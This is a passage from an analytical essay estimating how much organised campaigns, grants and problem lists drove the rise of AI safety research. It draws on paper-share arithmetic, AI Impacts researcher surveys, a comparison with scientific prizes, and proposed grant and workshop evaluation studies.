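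If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been roughly 40 safety papers in 2026, so about 960 are due to growth in the share. To have caused half of these, the campaigns would have to account for all 157 connected papers and 38% of the other 842. If half of the connected papers would have been written anyway, the campaigns would have to account for 48% of the other 842. Former students and shared benchmarks could explain some of the unconnected papers, but it is hard to believe they explain that many.

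The credit due to each cause also need not add up to 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety share would have been 1% with neither campaigns nor chatbots, 2% with campaigns alone and 5% with chatbots alone, and was 8.3% with both. Removing the campaigns would lower the share by 3.3 points, and removing the chatbots would lower it by 6.3. Together that is 9.6 points, more than the total rise of 7.3. This happens when each cause makes the other more effective, as it might if chatbots made researchers curious and the campaigns had already prepared problems and benchmarks for them.

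### What did AI researchers think?

If the campaigns changed minds, surveys should show it. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers with papers at leading conferences how much society should prioritize safety research compared with how much it does now. The 2019 figure comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Year | Researchers in the sample | Share who wanted more priority for safety |
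| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2019 | 524, some of whom answered only part of the survey | 68% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The figures for the other three years come from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 figure at 47% and warned that their broader definition of safety might explain some of the increase by 2019. The definition can't explain all of the increase, because the 2022 survey returned to the earlier wording and the figure was still 68%.

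Most of the change therefore came before ChatGPT. During the same period, safety advocates published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Open Philanthropy made its first grants to universities, but researchers also saw AI systems become much more capable. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the difference between their results is too small to be meaningful.

Favorable opinions evidently did not lead to many papers. In 2022 two thirds of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, but only 1% of main-track papers were about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) offers a possible reason. It described the alignment problem to respondents using Stuart Russell's summary, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority thought the problem was at least very important, and a majority thought it was harder than other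 problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, so a researcher could support safety research without choosing to do it.

The wording of the question also makes the results hard to compare over time. The baseline for "more than today" was very little in 2016 and a growing field in 2023, so support may have risen even though the share stayed at 70%. To check one possible problem with the definition, Grace and colleagues added research on bias to the examples for some respondents, and the answers hardly changed.

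Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the AI Impacts research and the 2019 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how AI Impacts asked about human extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. These criticisms apply more to the questions on extinction than to the one on research priorities.

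In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues instead surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted preprints on AI, asking them to write down what worried them most about AI. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control, compared with 11% about malicious use and 9% about misinformation. These results are compatible with the other surveys, because people can want more safety research without making extinction their main worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that more than three quarters of the experts it surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the answers O'Donovan and colleagues collected suggest that the campaigns did not persuade many researchers to adopt the campaigners' main worry as their own.

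There is no newer figure for the question on priorities. AlexChalk (2025) asked about recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that results from 2024 "should be out soon". Those results do not seem to have appeared.

### A comparison from other sciences

Researchers have measured the effect of something similar, scientific prizes, in other fields. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied what happens to a topic after someone wins a prize for work on it, in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They covered more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines and matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous decade, according to Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*.

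Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics gained 40% more papers and 37% more newcomers than the matched ones. Funding did not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that researchers see a prize as a sign that others take the topic seriously. The safety campaigns were also trying to show researchers that others took their topic seriously.

If the campaigns had increased safety research by the same 40%, the safety share in 2026 would have been about 6.0% without them. That would be a large effect for a few nonprofits and funders, but most of the rise would still have happened without the campaigns. The comparison is loose because the study covered established scientific prizes, while the safety contests were mostly for new work. Prize committees may also recognize topics that are about to grow quickly, and matching on past growth can't fully correct for this.

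Nothing comparable seems to exist for the safety campaigns. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on opinions around one event at Harvard, but people who change their opinions at an event may not go on to change their research topics.

### Studies that could settle it

Funders could compare grant recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, as they could for fellowships. The Alignment Project would be a good place to start, because it awarded 60 grants and turned down 41 other shortlisted applications. In three years, researchers could check how many people in each group had published safety research at a main conference. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 28 percentage points, so several funders would need to pool their records. A funder could also draw lots among borderline applications, as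 the British Academy has done for its small research grants, so that any later difference between winners and losers would be due to the grant or to chance.

A study of workshops could use the comparison that the Center for AI Safety's modelers recommended. It could start with researchers who had papers at the Center's 2022 workshop and match each with someone who had published on similar topics at the same conferences but did not take part. Suppose that safety rose from 20% to 35% of the participants' papers and from 18% to 30% of their matches' papers. The estimated effect would be 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the estimate would be 15 points, most of which would be due to ChatGPT and other events that affected everyone. Even 3 points could be too high, because people who submit to a safety workshop may already be planning to do more safety research.

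Citations could show whether the lists of problems had any influence. Researchers could read papers that cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" to see how they use the lists. An author who adopts a problem or an experimental setup from a list has probably learned something from it, while one who mentions it in the first paragraph may only be following custom. Researchers could then compare growth in the twelve problems on the 2021 list with growth in similar topics that Hendrycks and his colleagues left out, using the same kind of matching as Jin and colleagues. This would be the easiest of the three studies to begin because the data for the 2,328 conference papers are already public. Its main weakness is that people often learn about a problem from a supervisor or a benchmark and never cite the list.
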